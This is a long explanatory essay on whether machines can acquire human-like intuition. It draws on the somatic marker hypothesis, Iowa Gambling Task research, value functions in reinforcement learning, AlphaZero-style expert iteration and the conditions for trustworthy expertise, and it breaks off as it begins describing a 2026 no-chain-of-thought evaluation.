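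The day before, the same man had driven to the laboratory on icy roads. He saw a woman ahead of him skid, panic, brake and slide into a ditch, then drove calmly across the same patch of ice. Even Damasio doesn't claim that emotion improves every decision. He accepts that the lack of normal markers helped the man on the ice, and he thinks that emotion misleads people who fear flying more than driving, although driving between the same two cities is far more dangerous.

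Two details of Damasio's hypothesis matter for machines. First, markers can bias a choice without the person feeling anything, and he thinks many everyday decisions happen this way. Second, the body doesn't have to take part. The brain can itself produce the pattern of activity that a racing heart would have caused, a shortcut that Damasio calls the "as if body loop" and suspects is now more common than the route through the body. If he is right, a decision-maker needs an early signal of whether an option is good or bad, but that signal doesn't have to be a feeling.

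### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot passed nearly every test he took, so Damasio's group designed one that resembled the decisions he got wrong. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one card at a time. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this in advance. The table combines Damasio's payoffs with the loss frequencies in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

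| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Total penalty in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money in the long run. In the first experiment, 44 healthy people tried all four decks and gradually came to prefer C and D, settling on them about halfway through. Six patients with ventromedial damage kept playing mostly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

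In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then tested whether the body reacts to a bad deck before the player knows it is bad. They measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes people sweat slightly. They also interrupted the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it.

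Healthy players began to make good choices before they could say which strategy worked best. Their skin also began to react just before a risky choice, when they couldn't yet say that it was risky. The patients never developed these anticipatory reactions, although their skin responded normally when they lost money. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does, and that without such biases knowledge may not be enough for people to choose well.

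### What the players knew

This conclusion depends on the players having been ignorant when they started to choose well. Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted this in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*. The original experimenters had asked players to say everything they knew about what was going on in the game. People often leave things out when they answer such a broad question, especially things they are still unsure of.

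Maia and McClelland therefore had 20 students play the game with a more detailed questionnaire, while another 20 answered the original questions. The new questionnaire asked players to rate each deck and to name the one they would keep if they could have only one. It also asked how much each deck paid, how many losses to expect in ten cards and how large the average loss was. From these last three answers the researchers calculated what a player should expect to gain or lose per card:

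$$\text{expected net} = \text{win} - \frac{\text{losses in ten cards}}{10} \times \text{average loss}$$

A player who said that deck A paid $100 on every card and lost $250 on five cards out of ten had in effect given the deck's correct average result, a loss of $25 a card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25).

Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, judging each one by the results the player had seen so far. The high-paying decks are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that point is choosing sensibly.

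At every interruption from the 20th card on, most players could identify one of the two best decks. Their answers were more reliable than their choices, perhaps because some were still exploring or enjoyed risk. Nearly everyone who chose well also gave figures that would have justified the choice. Apart from a few early choices that were probably luck, there were only two exceptions. One player had chosen at random for most of the game, and the other gave a good reason in words.

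This doesn't prove that the players used what they knew. Maia and McClelland allow that an unconscious process may also have been at work, and they cite other research in which people couldn't report what was influencing them. The gambling task is also a poor test of intuition, because players can take their time and see their results as plain numbers, while a nurse glancing at a patient can do neither. The finding removes the best evidence that gut feeling comes before knowledge, but gut feeling may still come first in other situations.

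### What the skin responses measure

The sweating could have another explanation, because the bad decks in the original game also had the larger swings between winning and losing. Maia and McClelland describe an experiment by Tomb and colleagues that gave the larger swings to the good decks. In that version, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Skin conductance may therefore reflect how much is at stake, regardless of whether the likely result is good or bad.

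Damasio and his colleagues replied that a bodily reaction could mark a good option in one game and a bad option in the other. That is possible, but the player would then need another signal to tell which kind of option the reaction marked, and Maia and McClelland point out that nobody had found one.

Later research gives the hypothesis only weak support. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of healthy players. Across 15 studies, stronger anticipatory responses went with better play, with a correlation of 0.22. Across eight studies, the difference in response between good and bad decks was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.10. These correlations account for about 5% and 1% of the variation, and even these figures may be too high because researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

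Fernie and Tunney (2013) tested the order of events directly in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*. They found that learning on the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT) followed knowledge of the task, but not differences in bodily response. The more recent *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports inconsistent results from two experiments, even for the body's reaction to the outcome itself. Losses raised skin conductance more than gains in one experiment, while gains raised it more in the other.

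### Why the patients choose badly

The patients do lose the game, even though some of them know better, and that still needs an explanation. Maia and McClelland suggest that they have trouble giving up a choice that used to win. Deck B wins $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty, a loss of $1,250. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks had no early lead, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. In a simpler task, patients with damage in the same area could say that the rewards had been switched, but kept responding as before. Elliot switched sorting rules without difficulty, so if he had this problem, it must have been specific to rewards.

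*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews several decades of research on patients with damage to this region. Much of it suggests that the damage impairs the ability to judge what things are worth. A patient may prefer one item to a second and the second to a third, but then choose the third over the first. In one experiment, patients kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. But at least one study found that patients valued things consistently.

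The evidence that these patients lose their feelings is more mixed. Some studies found less regret and sadness, but others found normal regret, or normal reactions when experimenters tried to change the patients' mood. Many patients are angrier than before. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients reject unfair offers more often than healthy people do, even though this costs them money, which is hard to explain by a lack of emotion.

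The damage also has effects that Damasio's hypothesis doesn't address. Some patients sincerely report memories of things that never happened. They are also worse at recognising emotions in faces, partly because they look less at the eyes, and they improve when told to look there. Because the damage affects memory, attention, anger and the sense of what things are worth, studies of these patients can't isolate how much feeling contributes to good decisions.

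### Emotion as a value function

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has described a similar idea in machine-learning terms. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human "value function" in some important way that evolution has hardcoded.

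A value function estimates, before the outcome is known, how well things will turn out from the present situation. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning. In the simplest form of such training, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and then receive a single score, which is used to adjust all of those steps together. The model learns nothing until that score arrives. A value function can evaluate the model's progress along the way. Sutskever's example is a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something has gone wrong.

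The standard way to learn from such verdicts is temporal-difference learning, which compares the estimate for one situation with the estimate for the next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \delta$$

Here *V(s)* is the value of the current situation, *V(s′)* is the value of the next one, and *r* is any reward received on the way. The discount *γ* sets how much future results count, and the learning rate *α* sets how much each surprise, *δ*, changes the estimate.

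Suppose a chess program treats value as its chance of winning. It gets no reward until the game ends, so *r* = 0, and we can set *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.1. The program puts its chance at 0.60. It makes a careless move, the opponent takes a bishop, and the program now puts its chance at 0.25. Then

$$\delta = 0 + 1 \times 0.25 - 0.60 = -0.35$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow 0.60 + 0.1 \times (-0.35) = 0.565$$

The program has already lowered its rating of the position that led to the loss, even though there may be 40 moves left to play. It can use the same negative surprise to make the careless move less likely. Suppose it reaches this position in a later game from an earlier one that it also rated at 0.60. The surprise is now 0.565 − 0.60 = −0.035, and the earlier position's rating drops to 0.5965. Over many games, the lower ratings spread back towards the decision that first caused the trouble.

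A program without a value function has to wait for the result of a game before it can learn from its moves. If it loses, it makes all its moves in that game slightly less likely, including the good ones. If it plays a careless move but wins because the opponent later blunders, it makes the careless move more likely. Over enough games these wrong adjustments average out, so the program still learns, but it needs more games.

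The early signal is only useful if the estimate is good. If the program misjudges a good bishop sacrifice as a mistake, it learns to avoid it. Sutskever sees the same weakness in people, whose hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful. But he thinks emotions still work well in modern life because they are simple, and a simple signal can be useful in a very wide range of situations.

Sutskever's idea overlaps with Damasio's, since in both an early judgement replaces a long wait or a long calculation. Damasio is mainly concerned with how markers make the choice at hand manageable, and Sutskever with learning. A value function can serve both purposes, because a program can learn from it and also use it to pick the move that leads to the most promising position.

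### Do machines lack a value function?

The medical evidence is less clear than Sutskever's story suggests. He didn't name the patient, though the details resemble those of Elliot, who spent afternoons sorting, and the other man, who took half an hour to decide on a date. Elliot still had brief flashes of anger, so he had not lost all emotion. Damage to this brain region can also impair much else, so his failures don't show what happens when a person loses only emotion.

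Patel asked Sutskever whether a model could pick up something like a value function from pre-training, its initial training on a vast body of text. Sutskever said that it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious". He added that anything that can be done with a value function can be done without one, "just more slowly". By his account, then, lacking a value function would slow a machine's learning but not limit what it can eventually do.

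Machines often have a value function. Sutskever's remark that value functions did not play a very prominent role was about how companies were training their models at the time. Ace had a critic that scored its choices during training, and DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned to estimate its chances from a position on the board. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a separate value network, instead comparing each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question.

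Patel, citing the R1 paper, said that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished attempt is, because there are so many ways to approach a problem. A programmer, for example, can start with the wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Sutskever replied that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that he fully expected value functions to be useful. Researchers can test who is right without giving a machine emotions.

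The gambling task needs even less. As Maia and McClelland point out, each card shows its win and its loss at once, so there are no delayed consequences to foresee. A program could simply keep a running average for each deck. After nine cards from deck B, the average would be +$100. The tenth card pays $100 and costs $1,250, which brings the average to

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + (100 - 1250)}{10} = -25.$$

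A simple program that usually picked the deck with the best average, and occasionally tried the others, would soon leave deck B and outscore the patients. That doesn't mean it could have run Elliot's life any better than he did, because it would first have had to estimate the payoffs of choices such as taking on a business partner, which is harder than averaging the payoffs shown on cards.

### What evolution supplies

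Sutskever left open which part of the human value function is hardcoded by evolution. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more specific in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch within a lifetime and a part that works largely as the genes specify. The learning part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and most of the amygdala, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. The innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, supplies the reward signals, for example by making pain bad and sweet food good.

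When Byrnes says the cortex learns "from scratch", he means that what it knows comes from experience. He thinks genes still determine how it is wired and how it learns. His view fits Erdil's point that the genome is far too small to list the strengths of the brain's connections. It doesn't fit the popular picture of the limbic brain well, because it puts the amygdala and the hypothalamus on opposite sides of the main division.

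His account also separates reward from value, while the term "hardcoded emotion" covers both. A rat doesn't have to learn that an electric shock is bad, but it does have to learn to fear a tone that comes before the shock. The shock acts as a negative reward signal, and the fear of the tone is a learned estimate of value. The nurse may likewise have been born with a tendency to be upset by other people's suffering, but she had to learn how a patient looks an hour before he collapses. If Byrnes is right, most of her intuition is learned, and the reasons it matters to her come from evolution.

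To match her judgement, engineers would then need a learning method about as good as the cortex's and a suitable reward. The machine could learn for itself what she has learned, so engineers would not have to copy it. The reward would not have to resemble hers either. For example, a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate could get one point for each correct prediction.

A machine that *cares* about the patient would be much harder to build. Engineers would need to know how the innate circuits produce compassion, which Byrnes regards as an unsolved problem. The small genome suggests the circuits are fairly simple, but researchers would still have to find them.

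Some neuroscientists think the cortex has more built-in knowledge at birth than Byrnes allows. Newborns prefer to look at faces, for example, though Byrnes attributes this to the brainstem. If he is wrong about the cortex, a machine would need either more built-in knowledge or more data to make up for the lack of it.

### Feeling, evaluation and goals

People who say that machines lack emotion may mean that machines feel nothing, that they have no quick sense of which options are good, or that they don't want what people want. These deficits are separate, and the patients provide much better evidence about some than about others.

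The evidence that good decisions depend on emotion is strongest for quick evaluation. Elliot had the facts, could reason about them and could list his options, but he couldn't settle on one that served him well. His case, and the experiments in which patients choose inconsistently, suggest that even intelligent people choose poorly without a working sense of what things are worth. Machines also need a way to judge what things are worth, but engineers already know how to provide one in some domains.

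There is much less evidence that the evaluation has to be felt. Damage to the same tissue changed both the patients' feelings and their evaluations, so either change could have caused their poor decisions. To separate the two, researchers would need to study people who feel nothing but can still tell good options from bad. Damasio's own hypothesis allows an unfelt marker to guide a choice. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if "emotion" means a fast signal of value, but unproven if it means a conscious feeling.

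Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex share less money with strangers and are less likely to repay a partner who has trusted them. They are also more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. People who suffered the damage in early childhood also approve of violence that plainly serves only the person who commits it. These findings are a reason to care what goals a machine has before giving it power over people, but they are not evidence that its judgement would be poor.

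## How a learned system could acquire intuition quickly

If experience taught the nurse most of what she notices, a machine with enough experience might learn to notice the same things. Three arguments suggest that this could happen soon. First, a fast judgement is too brief for many steps, so a network of modest depth could carry it out. Second, a system that already reasons well can use its slow reasoning to train its fast answers. Third, psychologists have worked out the conditions, including feedback, under which people's intuitions deserve trust, and machines can sometimes meet those conditions better than people do.

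### A hundred steps

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain does its quickest work in remarkably few steps. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give the arithmetic. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If it needs five, the longest possible chain of responses in half a second is

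$$\frac{500 \text{ ms}}{5 \text{ ms per step}} = 100 \text{ steps}.$$

The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were far less general. The computer scientist Kevin Knight also estimated that people need only about a hundred steps, but he started from a shorter time. He wrote that people interpret a scene in a tenth of a second, while the computers of his day could not do it in ten million steps.

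The brain can make intuitive judgements quickly because huge numbers of neurons work at once. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Bob threw a ball for charity". In their model, each meaning of a word has its own unit. Units for compatible meanings excite each other, while units for incompatible meanings suppress each other. At first "ball" mainly activates its most common meaning, a sphere. The words "for charity" then strengthen the other meaning, a dance. As the activation of "sphere" falls, the activation of "propelled" falls too, and the network settles on the reading in which Bob hosted a dance. All the units adjust together, so the network doesn't have to try the combinations of meanings one by one.

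Neurons also send each other very little information. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, estimates that a neuron firing 100 times a second conveys about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. He infers that single neurons can't pass complex ideas to each other. The brain's knowledge must lie mostly in its pattern of connections, much as a trained network's knowledge lies in its parameters.

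Andrew Ng, who had led Google's first large deep-learning project, offered managers a rule of thumb in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. Sutskever had gone further in 2014, when he presented a network that translated between languages. He proposed that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. He reasoned that a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, or about ten times in a tenth of a second, and that each firing corresponds to one layer. In a 2024 lecture on the same work, he explained that he had chosen ten layers because that was the depth researchers knew how to train in 2014.

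The true number could be nearer 10 or 100, depending on how long the judgement takes and what counts as a step. Artificial networks have long been deep enough for either. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers, each performing two operations in sequence, for a total of 192 steps per token.

The amount of arithmetic is also comparable. On Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, the brain performs between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ in half a second. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. If a model with a trillion active parameters reads a patient's chart of 1,000 tokens, its forward pass takes

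$$1{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{12} = 2 \times 10^{15} \text{ operations},$$

which falls within the brain's range. Most of the nurse's brain is also busy with other things while she looks at the patient, such as keeping her upright.

### What the step count leaves out

Sutskever's version assumes that an artificial unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total, does roughly what a neuron does. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London examined this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict it well. Much of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor, a channel whose response depends on the local voltage. When the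 researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

Suppose each step in the brain takes eight artificial layers to reproduce. Ten steps would then take 80 layers, which is an ordinary depth. A hundred steps would take 800, which is much deeper than GPT-3, although researchers had trained image classifiers with more than 1,000 layers by 2016. The larger figure is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the network must reproduce every neuron's firing to the millisecond. A program can judge well which patients are getting worse without imitating a nurse's neurons.

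A more serious objection is that the step count shows only that a suitable network could exist. Training may never find the connection settings that would produce the nurse's judgements. Feldman and colleagues themselves treated learning as a way to improve networks that people had designed, and did not expect it to replace design. Ballard (1987) warned that a realistic learning method must work for very large numbers of units. He noted that studies of large systems had so far avoided internal units, which have no direct connection to the input or output. A network needs these units to capture the less obvious regularities in its data.

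Elman (1993) then found that extra capacity sometimes seemed to do harm. His networks failed to learn when they started with a full, adult-like memory, and succeeded only when their memory started small and gradually grew. If that were a general rule, scaling would be a poor route to intuition. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) trained similar networks on similar artificial languages and found no advantage in starting small. Deep learning has since largely answered Ballard's worry too, because networks with many layers of internal units now learn from enormous numbers of examples.

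The objection still holds for particular skills. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has only 12 layers. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber (2024) report that it can't multiply beyond four digits by four when trained in the standard way, on problems and their answers. But if it first learns to write out the working, it can then multiply nine digits by nine without doing so, with up to 99% accuracy. Suitable weights for the network therefore existed, but training needed the help of deliberate, written steps to find them.

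### Training on one's own deliberation

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reviews research on how people turn slow reasoning into fast judgement. Novices tend to reason carefully through a problem but often do badly because they don't know which features matter, while experts usually see what to do at once. Practice also frees up attention for learning the next skill. For example, children who already play one instrument learn a second one faster, possibly because they no longer have to work out the notes on the page.

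A machine can do the same with a method known as expert iteration. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced that name in 2017, in a paper on the board game Hex that drew the comparison with Kahneman's two systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from the same year, is the most famous example. It started with the rules of chess and a network whose moves were random, and repeated this cycle:

1. The network looks at a position and, in one forward pass, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win (its value function).
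2. A search program explores about 800 continuations. It begins with the moves that the network prefers and shifts its effort towards those that turn out well.
3. The program plays a move, favouring the ones it explored most, and carries on against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first-glance probabilities move towards the shares of effort that the search gave each move, and its estimate moves towards the actual result.
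5. The improved network guides the next search, which therefore wastes less time on bad moves and sees further.

The fourth step is where deliberation becomes intuition. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search looks ahead, discovers that A loses a knight three moves later, and spends 70% of its effort on B. If *p* is the network's probability for a move and *π* is the search's share, one simple training step is

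$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \, e^{\pi_i - p_i}}{\sum_j p_j \, e^{\pi_j - p_j}}$$

The exponent is positive for moves that the search rated higher than the network did, so their probabilities grow. The division makes the new probabilities add up to one. For A, B and C, the top line comes to 0.402, 0.448 and 0.100, which add up to 0.950, so B's new probability is 0.448 / 0.950 = 0.47. The table follows the same position through a second cycle, in which the search is better guided and favours B more strongly.

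| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network's first glance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Search's share of effort | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| First glance after one training step | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Second search's share of effort | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| First glance after two training steps | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

After two cycles, the network favors B immediately, without having to find the lost knight, and its output contains no reference to one. Training also changes its output for positions it has never encountered, because the network uses the same parameters for all positions.

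AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Over the full nine hours of training, it played 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500, so AlphaZero played about 240 times as many. It learned far less from each game than a person does, but it played so fast that its training took only hours.

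DeepMind measured how well AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program, played with and without search. With search, it was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. When the network alone chose the move it rated highest, without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. That is far below the full program but close to the 3,144 of the original AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015. The later network could therefore play nearly as well without search as its predecessor had with it. Search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger, but a machine's intuition only has to be better than a person's, not better than the same machine's play with search.

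### Chess without search

For the 2024 paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to score the moves available in each position. This gave them about 15 billion scored moves, which they used to train a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To choose a move, the network rates each legal option once and picks the best, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

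Playing blitz (fast chess) on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. People often resign when they are clearly losing, while many programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing won games. When it rated several moves as certain to win, it could switch between them without making progress, so the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in those positions. The network also received only the current board as input, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

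Both weaknesses come from having no plan and no memory, not from failing to recognise a good position. However, even with billions of examples, the network remained weaker than Stockfish, the chess engine it learned from, so some of what search finds seems hard to learn as an immediate judgement.

In this case, the machine played chess by intuition and only the people could calculate, which reversed the roles usually expected of them.

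### Reasoned answers without the reasoning

Language models can learn from their own deliberation in much the same way. A model writes out its reasoning, a person or program checks the final answer, and the model then trains on the question and answer without the reasoning.

Removing all the written working at once often fails, as the multiplication example shows. Deng, Choi and Shieber therefore removed it gradually. They trained the model to write every step, then repeatedly deleted the opening tokens of the working and retrained it until only the answer remained. At each stage the model had to do a little more of the work inside its layers. With this method, Mistral 7B, a mid-sized model, solved more than half of a standard set of school word problems without writing any steps.

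Researchers at Meta tried the simpler approach in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu and colleagues, 2024). They had a model answer questions using various slow procedures, such as rephrasing the question first or ignoring irrelevant parts of it. They then kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed and trained the model to give those answers directly. Several procedures transferred well, but step-by-step reasoning for mathematical word problems did not.

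The hundred-step argument helps explain the limit. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do the work of a long piece of reasoning only if many of the steps can run in parallel or a shortcut leads to the same answer. Long multiplication has many steps that can run in parallel, but a proof in which each line depends on the one before may not. In that case, the most that training can give is a good sense of which line to try next, which is what mathematicians usually mean by intuition.

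Expert iteration also requires deliberation to give better answers than a first glance. In chess it always does, given enough time, because the rules are exact and the search can simulate any line of play. It is much less clear that an hour of written reasoning about whether a friend is hurt improves on a quick look at her face. If the reasoning is wrong, training will teach the machine to reach the same wrong answers more quickly. The LessWrong post *An observation on self-play* notes that programs that learn by playing against themselves don't run short of data, since each opponent supplies new problems for the other, but that their successes in games such as chess and Dota 2 had not carried over to the open-ended range of tasks that language models handle.

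A system can sometimes learn from hindsight instead of search. A hospital program could take ten minutes to analyze a patient's whole record, including test results that came back the next day, and work out when he began to decline and which early signs indicated it. A second network would then learn to reach the same conclusion from only the first hour's readings. Ace likewise learned with help from a critic that had more information than it did. This method requires a record of what happened to the patient, but not a simulator of him.

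A system that reasons well can produce its own training examples for fast judgement, in any quantity, wherever something can check its conclusions. Training on these examples is the most direct way to get from the abilities machines already have to the ones they supposedly lack.

### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that a person's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. They call an environment "valid" if certain cues have a stable relationship with what happens next. They rate medicine and firefighting as fairly high in validity, but say the price of a single share and long-term political events have practically none. They also warn that confidence in a hunch is not a reliable sign that it is accurate.

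One of Klein's cases, retold by Sotala, shows what a valid environment makes possible. A fire lieutenant took his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire, but the fire barely reacted when they sprayed it with water. Something felt wrong, so he ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he recalled that the room had been much too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet for such heat. He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was behaving differently, and he couldn't have learned to do that if kitchen fires varied at random.

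A valid environment isn't enough to build intuition if people don't find out how their judgements turned out. Larrick and Feiler say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience has to provide immediate and accurate feedback, which is possible only if the task is predictable. *Expertise*, a chapter on corporate decisions, applies this to the fields where Meehl's simple formulas beat the experts. Recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how the people they choose perform, and judges don't quickly learn what happened to the people they paroled.

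The distinction resolves an apparent conflict about war. Hill and Gerras distrust commanders' instincts, while Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as a highly valid but uncertain environment. In both, the best move reliably improves the odds without guaranteeing success. But a general may fight only one or two wars, whereas a poker player sees the results of thousands of hands.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform, in lists that Sotala reproduces. The good performers include weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors. The poor performers include psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors, parole officers and people who read lie detectors. At least nine of the twelve professions on the poor list mainly judge other people, and hardly any on the good list do.

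This counts against the view that judging people is the kind of intuition machines are least likely to match. The lists are old, though, and they cover formal decisions about strangers, often about what someone will do months or years later. Reading a face in conversation is a different task. A joke that hurts somebody usually gets a reaction within a second, and most people have had that kind of feedback since infancy.

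### What machines can learn that people can't

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to machines, except that the feedback need not be prompt. A person needs prompt feedback because otherwise she forgets the case or never hears the result. A learned system trains on records, which can link a cue to an outcome that came years later.

It can also pool far more cases than one person ever sees. Suppose half of a company's recruits do well, but 55% of those with a certain trait do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, someone would need about

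$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} = 784$$

recruits with the trait, where 7.84 is the standard statistical factor for those two risks. A recruiter who hires 20 such people a year would need 39 years, and would have to hear how each of them turned out. A program with 100,000 old personnel files could find the pattern in an afternoon.

From these conditions it is possible to work out where machine intuition should be strong and where everybody's should be weak.

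| Surroundings | Outcomes | People's intuition | Machines' intuition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | The person soon sees them | Good | Good, given the same cues | Chess, firefighting |
| Regular | Somebody records them, but the person rarely hears | Poor | Good | Hiring, parole |
| Regular | Nobody records them | Poor | Poor | Many intelligence assessments |
| Irregular | Feedback doesn't help | Poor | Poor | Single share prices, distant politics |

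In the first row, people should keep an advantage where they get cues that the machine doesn't. A firefighter, for example, feels the heat through his gloves. Cameras and other sensors can narrow that gap, but only if someone installs them and keeps the data.

Records can also be misleading in ways the table doesn't show. A parole board learns whether the people it released committed new crimes, but not whether the people it kept in prison would have. A program's warnings can also distort the records it learns from. If the program raises the alarm, the nurse acts and the patient recovers, the file may show a false alarm. A system trained on such files without correction would learn not to raise the alarm for similar patients, even though its earlier warnings had saved them.

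The last row can change. Sotala points out that weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork and became a valid field when meteorologists developed better theories and methods. He suspects that predicting individual behaviour could also become valid. By 2015, simple statistical tools could already use people's "likes" on Facebook to describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Some things will remain unpredictable, however. Kahneman and Klein's example is how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

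### How fast a capable system could gain expertise

Sotala's main question was how quickly a machine that learned roughly as people do could match and then surpass human experts. He divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations. Klein found that people's simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six changes of state, probably because working memory can't hold more. Computer models can track thousands of variables, although combining models of very different things in one simulation would be harder.

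Critics such as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replied that people get a great deal of feedback without interacting with anyone. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess the grandmaster's next move, check it, and look for what they missed when they are wrong. A machine could do this with any kind of record, and with many records at once. Language models now train in a similar way, by predicting the next word instead of the next move.

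A nurse who cares for 500 new patients a year meets 10,000 in 20 years, while a program that read one patient's file every second would get through 10,000 in less than three hours. Once it had read the old files, however, it would get new outcomes only as fast as patients recovered or declined. Hibbard's objection is therefore strongest for a new disease, or a new kind of ward, for which no files exist.

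Sotala also thought machines might learn more from each example than people do. Some people learn much faster than others from the same experience, and child prodigies can reach a professional standard with far less practice. Human brains face limits that have nothing to do with how useful extra intelligence would be, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy neurons use. It would be a strange coincidence if those limits happened to allow the best possible learning speed. This is a good reason to think faster learners are possible, but it doesn't show how to build one, and the brain may still be well ahead of anything engineers know how to make.

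He concluded that rapid progress to expert level and beyond could not be ruled out, and that its pace would depend on hardware and algorithms. He also conceded that the AI of 2017 could master only fields with clear, objective standards of performance.

He wrote that theorem-proving programs could often identify valid steps but not the ones worth taking, and that a learned sense of promising steps might eventually give them superhuman mathematical ability. The proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that he was right about the ability. It is harder to say how much of it is intuition, because the models that produce such proofs can also reason at great length.

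Sotala suggested that a machine could develop social skill without talking to anyone, by testing its predictions of what people will do next against recorded conversations online. The recordings can be used to check its guesses about behaviour, but not about feelings that people keep to themselves.

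## How well models judge without deliberating

We learn little about a model's intuition when it proves a theorem after writing pages of reasoning. To test its fast judgement, researchers make it answer without writing anything first. Developers call written reasoning a "chain of thought", or CoT, so this is known as no-CoT testing. These tests put the model in roughly the nurse's position at her first glance, and they bear on the half of premise 3 about response speed.

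### A three-minute glance

In June 2026, AI safety researchers Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The questions covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, the use of software tools and other subjects. The researchers used special prompts and limits on the form of the answer to keep the models from reasoning in writing first.

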